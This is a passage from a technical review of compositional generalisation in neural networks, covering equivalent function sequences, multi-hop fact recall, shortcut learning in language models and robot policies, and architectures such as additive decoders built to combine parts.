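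With the string functions, direct models also succeeded on many held-out sequences, especially those with four to six operations. To find out why, the group added an identity operation, which leaves the string unchanged, to the random functions. A sequence with the identity in second place computes the same function as one with the identity in fifth place. Adding it raised the direct models' accuracy on held-out sequences from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The models had learned to ignore the identity, which is useful but doesn't require combining the other functions in a new way.

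### What happens as equivalents enter training

For the string functions, Pruthi's group had to find equivalent sequences by experiment. They ran every sequence on 1,000 inputs and linked two sequences if their outputs agreed on at least 1 per cent of the inputs. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed a class. The 720 possible orders of six operations fell into 14 classes.

The researchers then moved sequences between training and test data, so that a growing share of the test sequences had an equivalent in training.

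| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stayed below 100 per cent even with full sharing because some equivalences hold for only part of the inputs and some classes are small. Fine-tuned versions of Google's one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model showed the same dependence.

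The result depends on what counts as equivalent. In another comparison, two sequences had to agree on a larger share of inputs to be treated as equivalent.

| Agreement required | Accuracy, no shared classes | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

If two sequences must agree on at least 95 per cent of inputs to count as the same, then two that agree on 90 per cent count as different. One can then appear in training and the other in the test, so a model that merely repeats what it learned looks as if it had composed.

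The lowest threshold makes the test very hard because it removes from training everything that even slightly resembles the test sequences. It may also remove particular patterns of operations. For example, one class consists of sequences that end with union and concatenate, so withholding it makes that ending rare in training. Some of the drop with string functions may therefore come from missing pairs of operations. The random functions avoid this problem because the researchers held out those sequences at random.

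The group also tested Llama 3, a Meta model with eight billion weights, on predicting the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The test used nine problems with six different solutions each. Fine-tuning on four solutions to a problem considerably improved predictions for that problem's other solutions, while fine-tuning on other problems helped only a little. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model had not simply linked names to outputs.

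This shows that equivalents can raise scores on a realistic benchmark, but not that they explain most of a model's success. Solutions to one problem may also share code, and the researchers could not control the order or number of operations in them. Predictions for a few of the nine problems improved even without equivalents in training. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

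### Why written steps help

A step-by-step model can handle a new sequence because each step is familiar. If y₀ is the original string and f₁, f₂ and so on are the operations in order, the model repeatedly computes

yⱼ = fⱼ(yⱼ₋₁).

At each step, a model that writes out the intermediate strings has to find the next operation in the instructions, read the string it has just written and apply the operation. For the random functions, it needs only six tables of 26 letters, or 156 entries. A direct model that stores a separate table for each of the 720 sequences needs 18,720 entries, and the tables it learns in training do not provide those for sequences it has not seen.

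Writing out intermediate results also lets the model reuse its weights. Once a result is part of the text, the model processes it from the first layer on, like the original string. A model that answers directly has to apply the second function in later layers than the first. Those layers have their own weights, so they need their own copy of the function's table.

But the model also has to learn to find the right operation, and this can fail when positions change. If sort is always among the first three operations in training, nothing teaches the model to carry it out in fifth place. Pruthi's group measured such changes by comparing how often each operation f occurs in each position j in the training and test data:

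D = average over j of Σ P_test(f at j) × log(P_test(f at j) / P_train(f at j)),

where the sum runs over all operations. D is zero if the frequencies match, and infinite if a test sequence has an operation in a place where it never occurred in training. Unlike a support condition, which a training set either meets or fails, D also registers gradual changes in frequency.

The researchers skewed the sampling so that half the operations were common in a given position in training and the other half were common there in the test. As D rose, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model. The skew also reduced the number of distinct training sequences, from 360 to 50 in the extreme case, so they compared the models with others trained on equally few sequences without the skew. After this control, position explained a smaller but still significant part of the decline with the string functions,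 and nearly all of it with the random functions.

How a model represents position also affects how well it handles changes in word order. Absolute position codes add a different vector to a word for each place in the text, so "sort" in first place and "sort" in fifth place are different inputs. Relative codes represent the distance between two words, and step-by-step models with these codes performed better when positions changed, particularly on the random functions. The steps still differ under relative codes, because each step adds a whole string to the text but moves only one word along the list of operations. The distance between a result and its instruction therefore keeps growing.

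With the string functions, step-by-step models also sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate strings but still gave the correct final one, so a high final score doesn't show that a model followed the steps it wrote. Models did not reach correct answers after incorrect steps with the random functions, where no equivalent sequence gave another way to reach the answer.

### Substituting parts of an input

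Direct models do succeed on some new combinations for which training contains no ready-made answer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, explain this by equivalence between parts of an input, where the task stays the same throughout. In their basic task, the input consists of three symbols and the answer is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

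The first function turns x₁ and x₂ into a hidden symbol b, and the second combines b with x₃. Suppose (A, B) and (C, D) produce the same b. Training examples then give the same answer for (A, B, x₃) and (C, D, x₃) whenever both occur, so a model can learn to treat the two pairs as interchangeable. If it has learned the answer for (A, B, G), it can give the same answer for (C, D, G), which was not in its training data.

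Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if, in the training data, they lead to the same answer in at least k shared contexts and to different answers in none. The coverage of a training set is its examples plus every input reachable from them by one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. According to the coverage principle, a model that relies only on such swaps can't be expected to generalise beyond this coverage.

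Chang and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with 50 symbols and randomly chosen functions. With 5,000 training examples, one shared context per swap was enough to reach every test input made from familiar parts, but the models needed stronger evidence. With 10,000 examples, test inputs supported by many shared contexts reached high accuracy much sooner than those supported by few, and inputs that such swaps could not reach stayed at chance. At about 20,000 examples, accuracy on the familiar parts rose sharply to 100 per cent.

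The group proved that a learner that needs k shared contexts requires a number of examples that grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

where n is the number of symbols. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and the experiments gave 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore required about 4.8 times as many examples, while the number of possible inputs grew eightfold. The exponent was the same for transformers with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights.

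In the successful networks, fragments with the same intermediate value b had similar internal representations. Interventions confirmed that the networks used these representations, so they had not stored each whole input separately. Pattern matching, as Chang and colleagues use the term, can therefore produce a reusable intermediate result, which a store of pairs would lack.

More functions or longer training might therefore raise the zero scores on random functions. Letter by letter, a sequence of two such functions has the same structure as the three-symbol task, since the first function and the letter determine a hidden letter for the second function to replace. But with six functions and no repeats, at most four second functions can show that two fragments are interchangeable. The models also trained for only 100 to 200 passes through the data, compared with up to 50,000 in the experiments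 on shared contexts.

If x₂ helps determine b and also directly affects the second function, two fragments with the same b can be substituted for each other only if they share x₂. In this case, the networks developed a separate code for b for each value of x₂, an entangled representation. They reached 96 per cent accuracy only after 36,000 passes through nearly all possible combinations.

Writing out b reduced the amount of data needed. For a task with three functions in a row, it lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. But when x₂ was used twice, the models did not reach perfect accuracy under the same training conditions. Their representations of b still partly depended on x₂.

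### Two facts in a row

Questions about facts can have the same structure. To name the year Barack Obama's wife was born, a model needs to recall that she is Michelle Obama and then recall her year of birth. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included all the individual facts and many two-hop facts, made by chaining pairs drawn from 95 per cent of the individual facts. The other 5 per cent never appeared in a combination during training.

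The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it got at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop facts right, even when both parts had appeared in other combinations. After about 50 times as much training, accuracy on these approached 100 per cent, a late generalisation known as grokking. Accuracy was still zero after two million steps on combinations of facts from the 5 per cent that had not appeared in any training combination.

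Where the network stored facts explains both results. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact in a combination and the upper layers looked up the second. The upper layers could use only facts stored in those layers, and storing a fact there didn't reduce the training loss unless the fact came second in some training combination.

A network that memorises everything has to store each two-hop fact separately. With 7.2 two-hop facts per single fact in training, this takes 8.2 entries per single fact, whereas storing the single facts in both places takes at most two. Wang and colleagues argue that long training favours the smaller solution. Consistent with this, the ratio of two-hop to single facts determined how quickly the network generalised, and enlarging the dataset without changing the ratio made no difference. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the network reached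 96.7 per cent accuracy on new two-hop facts before it had finished fitting the training set. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that long training doesn't always produce this kind of two-stage lookup, which can also develop without it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the first and second hops separately. Their network could use a fact as the first hop even if the fact had appeared only on its own in training, but it could use a fact as the second hop only if it had appeared in that role in training. When they changed the architecture so that information passed twice through the same weights, the second lookup could access the same stored facts as the first, and the network generalised to all types of combination. The original network had therefore learned the facts but could not retrieve them for the second hop, much as a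 network can represent a feature without using it.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in ordinary sentences. They trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining two facts, such as "When was X's closest friend born?".

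The group then added training texts that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. With the best format, the models correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about these people, including people whose two-hop questions were not used in fine-tuning. For people not in these texts, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every format. Accuracy on three-hop questions remained at about the same level for everyone.

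Larger models have had similar trouble with newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Perhaps the models had seen the real facts in enough contexts during pretraining to use them in either step of the inference.

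### Shortcuts when the steps stay unwritten

A model that solves multi-step problems in a single pass may have skipped the steps. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short chains of additions and subtractions, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the last value immediately.

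When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all test problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step problems, although neither length occurred in training. Interventions on its activity showed that it computed the intermediate values one after another.

Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 per cent when the equations were in random order. Errors depended strongly on whether variables came after a minus sign. In the example above, a model can skip a and b and chain the numbers as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the correct 9. If the second equation were b = 12 − a, the signs of the earlier numbers would flip and the shortcut would fail. On three-step problems in forward order, the model was always right when no variable came after a minus sign, but only 35 per cent of the time when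 two did.

GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from nearly 100 to about 30 per cent. This is good evidence that it used a shortcut when it had to answer immediately, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the test did not measure what it could do when allowed to write out its steps.

### What current models can do

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The facts in each question were unrelated, so models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

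GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9 and 34 per cent, and every model was close to chance on four-hop questions. Gemini processed a meaningless count from 1 to 300 before answering, and without the count it scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini reasoned in text that the interface did not return.

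*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better at such questions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although it still failed on some of the selected problems. The near-zero scores of small transformers clearly don't carry over to these systems. Training method and data also differ, so size alone may not explain the gain. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion words and word pieces of public text, still did not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question.

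When they write out their reasoning, the best models solve problems much harder than those in any of these tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Earlier in 2026, the company's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent.

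In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a generalised form of it. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody had found a proof before, so no training set could have contained an equivalent one. Composition equivalence therefore can't explain this success as a whole, though individual steps may well follow familiar patterns.

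Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, contrast such achievements with mistakes on simple tasks. Their benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as one puzzle with different names or layouts. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

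| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. Much of the drop is what occasional, unrelated errors would produce, rather than a failure to apply one rule to all variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered the same question correctly four times in a row 93.8 per cent of the time. If its failures on different questions were independent, it would succeed on a whole family 77.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it did. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, so the models usually had the ability but did not use it every time.

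Misreading images caused 73 per cent of wrong answers. More written reasoning hardly reduced these errors but greatly improved results on symbolic tasks. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families rose from 55.1 per cent at low effort to 97.5 per cent at high effort.

The errors most relevant to composition made up 8 per cent of wrong answers. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the usual answer to a well-known puzzle although a crucial detail was different. This resembles a shortcut, because the familiar wording normally predicts the answer. Such errors are probably rarer in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

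### What a test with known training data would have to show

Outsiders can't check which combinations appeared in the training data of most large models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, reduces the problem by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This helps rule out answers based on remembered associations, but it can't show whether the model had already been trained to use each fact as a second hop.

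With a complete record of the training data, researchers could sort test questions by what the model had already encountered.

| Test sequence | Experience of its parts in training | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, familiar function | In many combinations | Little, since the model may have learned the function as a whole |
| New function | In many combinations, in every position | Familiar parts can combine to give a new result |
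| New function | One part only on its own | The model can use a part in a role it has never had |

The last row is the hardest test, and the SCAN networks failed it with "jump". Before interpreting a failure, researchers would have to confirm that the model can carry out each part alone. They would also have to search for equivalent functions at a low threshold, because a search that finds only exact matches can leave close substitutes in the training data. If the model writes out its work, they should grade every step as well as the answer. Running the same questions without written steps would show whether the model can also combine the parts internally.

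The test would need a model of frontier size, so a company would probably have to run it or share its training records. Outsiders could get closer to such a test by inventing random functions after a model's training has ended and defining them in the prompt. Greenblatt's experiment with lookup tables is similar. When the prompt contained a table for every hop, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could answer all two-hop and three-hop questions if the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. With newly invented tables, the model could not have learned the combined function in advance, but it might still have practised looking up one table after another, and only the training records could show how much.

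## Whether removing the shortcut restores generalisation

If a shortcut stops a network from handling new combinations, weakening the correlation behind it should restore correct answers. If errors remain, the network must also lack something it needs to handle them. In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut alone explains the failure. Most experiments are harder to interpret because changing the training data usually changes several things at once.

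No training set can leave out a combination of familiar values and also remove the correlation completely. If red objects and circles both occur in training but red circles do not, then redness is evidence against "circle". Colour and shape would be independent only if red circles made up a share of the data equal to

(share of red objects) × (share of circles),

which is more than zero. Researchers can therefore only weaken the correlation, or change the network or its training so that it relies on the correlation less.

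### Robots that followed the camera angle

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from separate robot projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three such policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a drinks can, a task from a different part of the collection.

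The group attributes such errors to two properties of the data. Each part of the collection has little variety, and the parts hardly overlap, which the researchers call fragmentation. The camera view can then reveal which part a picture comes from, and with it the likely task. For two parts that share no viewpoints and no tasks, they measure the link between viewpoint and task as

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each part, in bits. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. With one viewpoint and one task per part, C = 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks per part, C = 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies the part in the second case, but it leaves four possible tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

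In simulation, the group trained policies on data with two parts, each pairing a different range of camera positions with a different set of object positions, then tested them on the swapped pairings. More variety within each part, or less distance between the parts, generally raised success from zero. The policies stopped following the shortcut and performing the wrong task before they began to perform the right one. But more variety did harm when it created new correlations. When the group used ten viewpoints instead of two but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new pairings fell to zero.

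A test on a physical robot used π0, a pretrained policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The first recordings showed one object from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. The researchers then added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint A | train | test | added later |
| Viewpoint B | test | train | added later |

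Without the third object, the policy succeeded in 20 per cent of test cases and had a shortcut score of 0.6, a human rating of how strongly it tended towards the wrong task. With the third object, success rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut score fell to zero, so the remaining quarter of attempts failed for some other reason.

Adding the third object made viewpoint less informative, but it also connected the grid of viewpoints and objects. With two viewpoints and three objects, connected support needs at least four training combinations, and the new training set had exactly four. The experiment therefore can't show which change improved the policy.

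The group also tried using an image model to redraw each recording from the other viewpoint. Success rose to 55 per cent, but the training data then included artificial versions of the combinations in the test.

Artificial images can work very well when only the appearance of a scene changes. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, used a video generator to give recordings new backgrounds and lighting. A policy trained only on real recordings never picked up a toy against a new background, but one also trained on the artificial videos succeeded in 17 of 20 trials.

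Across the tasks and policies tested, success in familiar surroundings also rose, from 40–60 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Removing the shortcut doesn't readily explain this, because the policies could still rely on the old background there. The group's measure of stability peaked at two artificial videos per real one and fell sharply at three, so more artificial data was not always better. These tests involved no new combinations of skills, so they show only that a policy can learn to cope with a new background.

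### Same scene, different instruction

All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, start from the same scene, so a policy can't identify the task from the first image. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that had learned these tasks. The policies succeeded in 89 to 97 per cent of attempts at the six familiar pick-and-place tasks, but in only 2 to 51 per cent at five new combinations of the same objects and targets.

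The shared scene did not remove the shortcut, because the picture changes as the robot moves. In training, a robot holding the wine bottle had always taken it to the rack or the top of the cabinet. When asked to put the bottle on the stove, a policy called π0.5 picked it up and put it on the rack. In 38 per cent of attempts at new combinations, this policy used the right object but completed a task from training, and these attempts make up most of its failures. The other three policies completed no task at all in 31 to 38 per cent of attempts, and these failures may have other causes.

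The researchers then built their own benchmark with cubes and plates in four colours. In the demonstrations, the robot put cubes only on plates of the same colour, and the test used the other 12 combinations. All the cubes and plates were present every time.

The CRAFT method keeps a picture from a demonstration and changes the instruction. Suppose the picture shows the robot reaching for the blue cube to put it on the blue plate. If the new instruction changes only the plate, the recorded movement is still correct. If it changes the cube to the green one, no demonstration shows the right movement from this picture.

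CRAFT handles this case by splitting the policy's internal representation into one part for the skill needed now and another for what the camera shows. It combines the skill part from the changed instruction with the camera part from a demonstration in which the robot did pick up the green cube, then trains on the movements from that demonstration.

The table shows success on the 12 new combinations. Two of the alternatives are LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes limited changes to pretrained weights, and CAG-VA, which is designed only to reduce reliance on the picture.

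| Method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| CAG-VA | 66.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Separately trained skills, run in sequence | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |

A robot that picked up the right cube and chose a plate at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so full fine-tuning did much worse than guessing the plate. On a longer task that ended with pressing a button, CRAFT raised success from about 1 per cent or less to between 32 and 63 per cent. On a physical robot with cubes and plates, it raised successes from 9 to 43 out of 60.

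Shortcuts may still have mattered for the two policies on which CAG-VA had weak results. The method trains a second policy without instructions, then amplifies the difference between the original policy's predictions and the second policy's. If the original policy hardly responds to instructions, there is little difference to amplify.

CRAFT's success is also hard to attribute to removing the shortcut, because the method builds in a form of composition by separating skill from camera view. This separation was not enough without changed instructions. Even with a training term that made skill codes reusable, success was only 0.3 per cent for π0.5 and 6.1 per cent for GR00T. Adding only instructions that changed the current step raised success to 14.7 and 12.1 per cent, and adding both kinds of changed instructions, as in the full method, raised it to 84.2 and 72.1 per cent. The researchers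 did not test the changed instructions without the term for reusable skills, which would have come closer to isolating the effect of removing the shortcut.

The method needs a fixed order of operations, labels for when each one begins and a demonstration of every skill. The changed instructions also named the combinations used in the test, and Yang and colleagues picked the best version of each policy by its success on those combinations, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

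In the button task, most of GR00T's successes were on the two combinations where the plate and button had the same colour, as in the demonstrations. It had learned to choose the cube separately, but had barely learned to separate the plate from the button. A stricter test would also leave some combinations out of the changed instructions.

### Features that predict nothing

Even a feature uncorrelated with the answer can impair generalisation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, studied two-layer networks whose input contains core features, which always indicate the class, and background features, which are independent of it. These occupy separate directions in the input, so neither entangled inputs nor shortcuts can explain a failure to generalise.

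During training, most of the relevant neurons come to respond to one class and stay silent for the other. The pull on such a neuron's weight for a background feature is proportional to the average of

If the neuron is active, the term is the strength of the background feature, multiplied by +1 for the neuron's own class or −1 for the other class. If the neuron is inactive, the term is zero.

Suppose the classes are circles and squares, equally common, and the background has an average brightness of 0.5 for both. If a neuron is always active, the circles pull its brightness weight by +0.25 and the squares by −0.25, which cancel out. If a neuron is active only for circles, its brightness weight receives just the +0.25 and grows, even though brightness is unrelated to shape.

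The neuron now responds to the sum of the core and background signals. If the background changes sharply at test time, this sum can fall below zero, and the ReLU unit then outputs zero, so the core signal is lost too. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a network reaches almost zero loss on data like its training data but keeps a substantial loss after the background shifts. This problem does not occur in a linear network, because every neuron is always active.

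This proof tests new background values, not new combinations of class and background. Background features lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the test. They are independent of the class in training, so every class already occurs with every kind of background, and no combination is left to hold out. The result does show that removing a feature's correlation with the class does not necessarily make a network ignore that feature. The network may learn an entangled code in which the background affects how strongly it represents the core feature.

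The same paper also tested whether networks can copy a good representation. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce the codes of pretrained encoders with the same design, such as CLIP. Linear classifiers did about as well on the copied codes as on the originals for familiar kinds of images. But on altered versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals.

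Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the difference, because any shortcut in the original codes should affect both networks equally. This argument isn't conclusive, because a copy could learn new shortcuts for predicting the code, such as inferring "cow" from grass if the two always occur together in its training images. The originals had also seen far more varied images. The group conjectures that varied pretraining leads networks to represent uncorrelated features linearly, which makes them less harmful, rather than removing them. This would fit the finding by Uselis and colleagues that more linearly factored encoders handle new combinations better.

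### Ignoring the changes or undoing them

A common response to shortcuts is to train for invariance, so that the network represents an object the same way whatever its background or lighting. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, compared this with an architecture built for composition. They used handwritten characters, photographs of objects and photographs of faces. The training data included clean images and six altered versions of each, such as blurred, rotated or colour-inverted. The test images had two to six alterations applied in sequence, with 160 different sequences in total.

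Every image appeared in all seven versions, so no alteration predicted the class and there was no shortcut to remove. Ordinary networks still got worse with each additional alteration and rarely beat chance with five or six. Much of this decline is unsurprising, since a blurred, noisy and distorted face is hard to recognise. But some pairs of alterations, such as rotation and colour inversion, lose no information, and the networks were still less accurate on these than on clean images.

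Training for invariance helped only slightly. On the handwritten characters, networks that represented the six single alterations more similarly were no more accurate on sequences of those alterations. A network can learn that a blurred image and a rotated image show the same object without learning to recognise the object in an image that is both blurred and rotated.

The researchers first trained the modular network to classify clean images. They then froze it and trained a separate module for each alteration to turn the network's internal representation of an altered image back into that of the clean one. For an image with several alterations, they applied the corresponding modules one after another. This method had the best average accuracy in nearly every comparison.

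The modular network had a large advantage, though, because the researchers told it, but not the other networks, which alterations each test image contained. It also needed matching clean and altered images in training, which are rare outside the laboratory. Its accuracy depended heavily on where its modules were placed, and on the face photographs it did much worse with a different random starting point. Mason and colleagues chose which of three starting points to present in their main results. The experiment shows that a suitable structure can help with sequences absent from training, but not that a network could find this structure by itself.

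### Decoders that add up their parts

Some architectures come with a mathematical guarantee. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, studied networks that encode each object in a picture in its own part of the code, called a slot. A decoder turns the slots back into a picture. It is additive if

picture = φ₁(slot 1) + φ₂(slot 2) + … + φ_K(slot K),

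where each function φ draws one object. Because nothing in the sum depends on two slots at once, the decoder draws an object in the same way whatever else is in the picture. If it has learned to draw every object correctly, it also draws new combinations correctly.

The encoder can still fail, since ordinary training doesn't require it to recognise combinations it has never seen. The researchers therefore added a second penalty. Their method takes slots from different training pictures, uses the decoder to combine them into new pictures, which in effect supply the missing training examples, and trains the encoder to recover the same slots. They proved that the whole network generalises to all combinations of the objects when it has both the additive decoder and this penalty. Experiments with artificial pictures supported the proof. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a related result for additive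 decoders in the same year.

Objects in the training set can be strongly correlated. In one of the paper's examples, two objects vary only in height and their heights rise and fall almost together, so the training pictures lie close to a diagonal in the space of possible heights. Nothing in such data would make an ordinary network generalise. Here the decoder's structure provides the missing constraint, so the correlation does not have to be removed.

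The theory requires that, for small changes in the scene, each pixel depends on at most one object. This excludes shadows and reflections that depend on several objects. The theory also covers only combinations of whole objects, not of properties like colour and shape, because a picture of a blue circle is not the sum of a picture of "blue" and a picture of "circle". The bump-drawing networks of Liang and colleagues failed by adding pictures of separate properties in this way.

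*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) gives a guarantee for generating new combinations without an additive decoder. The training data consist of a basic set and one further set for each factor, in which only that factor's average is shifted. For d factors, these d + 1 sets are enough to generate data for all 2^d combinations of shifts, with an error that approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

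The theorem assumes that the model receives the identity of the set each example comes from, that the factors are independent and normally distributed, and that the decoder maps different inputs to clearly different outputs. Since a normal distribution gives every combination of values some probability, unlimited data would include even the rarest ones. The theorem is therefore closer to a result about covering all combinations than about generalising to ones that never occur. It also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network, and the paper reports no experiments.

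### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which passed the "jump" test, gets its bias towards composition from its training tasks. In each task, the network sees a few examples in a small artificial language and must give the meaning of new phrases. Word meanings change from task to task, so a stored answer from one task is usually wrong in the next. A procedure for working out each word's meaning and combining the meanings helps in every task.

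This training removes the benefit of storing whole combinations and leaves the architecture unchanged, but someone has to supply many languages with the right kind of structure. The trained network failed on answers longer than any in its training, which supports the criticism by Willkomm and colleagues that such a network can succeed by fitting new symbols into familiar structures. The network generalises to new words and new phrases within a type of language it has practised. That goes well beyond fitting one held-out set, but the network has not learned to compose in general.

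### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A network that answers by colour will be wrong whenever colour is misleading, so it has to stop relying on this shortcut. The data can keep the correlation, however, if something else determines how the network treats new combinations. An additive decoder does this through its architecture. CRAFT does it by changing the instructions, even though its demonstrations contain only the correlated combinations.

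Removing the shortcut is not always enough to restore generalisation. The networks in Mason and colleagues' experiment had no shortcut and still failed on many sequences, and π0 still failed a quarter of its attempts after its shortcut behaviour disappeared. Kernel models also fail on transitive equivalence even when there is no shortcut.

Removing a shortcut probably helps most when the network already represents the core feature and can combine it with the other factors. This would explain why retraining only the last layer works so well for pretrained networks.

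None of these studies varied the shortcut while keeping the set of training combinations fixed. An experiment could do this with ten colours and ten shapes, using 40 of the 100 combinations in training, so that each colour occurs with four shapes and each shape with four colours. Both versions of the experiment would use these combinations. In the first, one shape would make up 91 per cent of the pictures for each colour and the other three shapes 3 per cent each. In the second, all four would be equally common. Guessing the shape from the colour would then be right at most 91 per cent of the time in the first version and 25 per cent in the second.

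Researchers could train an ordinary network and one with built-in composition on both the shortcut and balanced versions of the data. Both networks would need the same information about the factors and enough pictures of even the rarest combinations. Balancing the data should bring the ordinary network close to the compositional one if shortcuts are the main obstacle, but most of the gap should remain if the ordinary network lacks the ability to combine factors. Training on a third version with 80 balanced combinations would show how much additional coverage contributes. Researchers could use ten of the other 20 combinations to choose the best version of each network, and would have to hold out the last ten until the final test.
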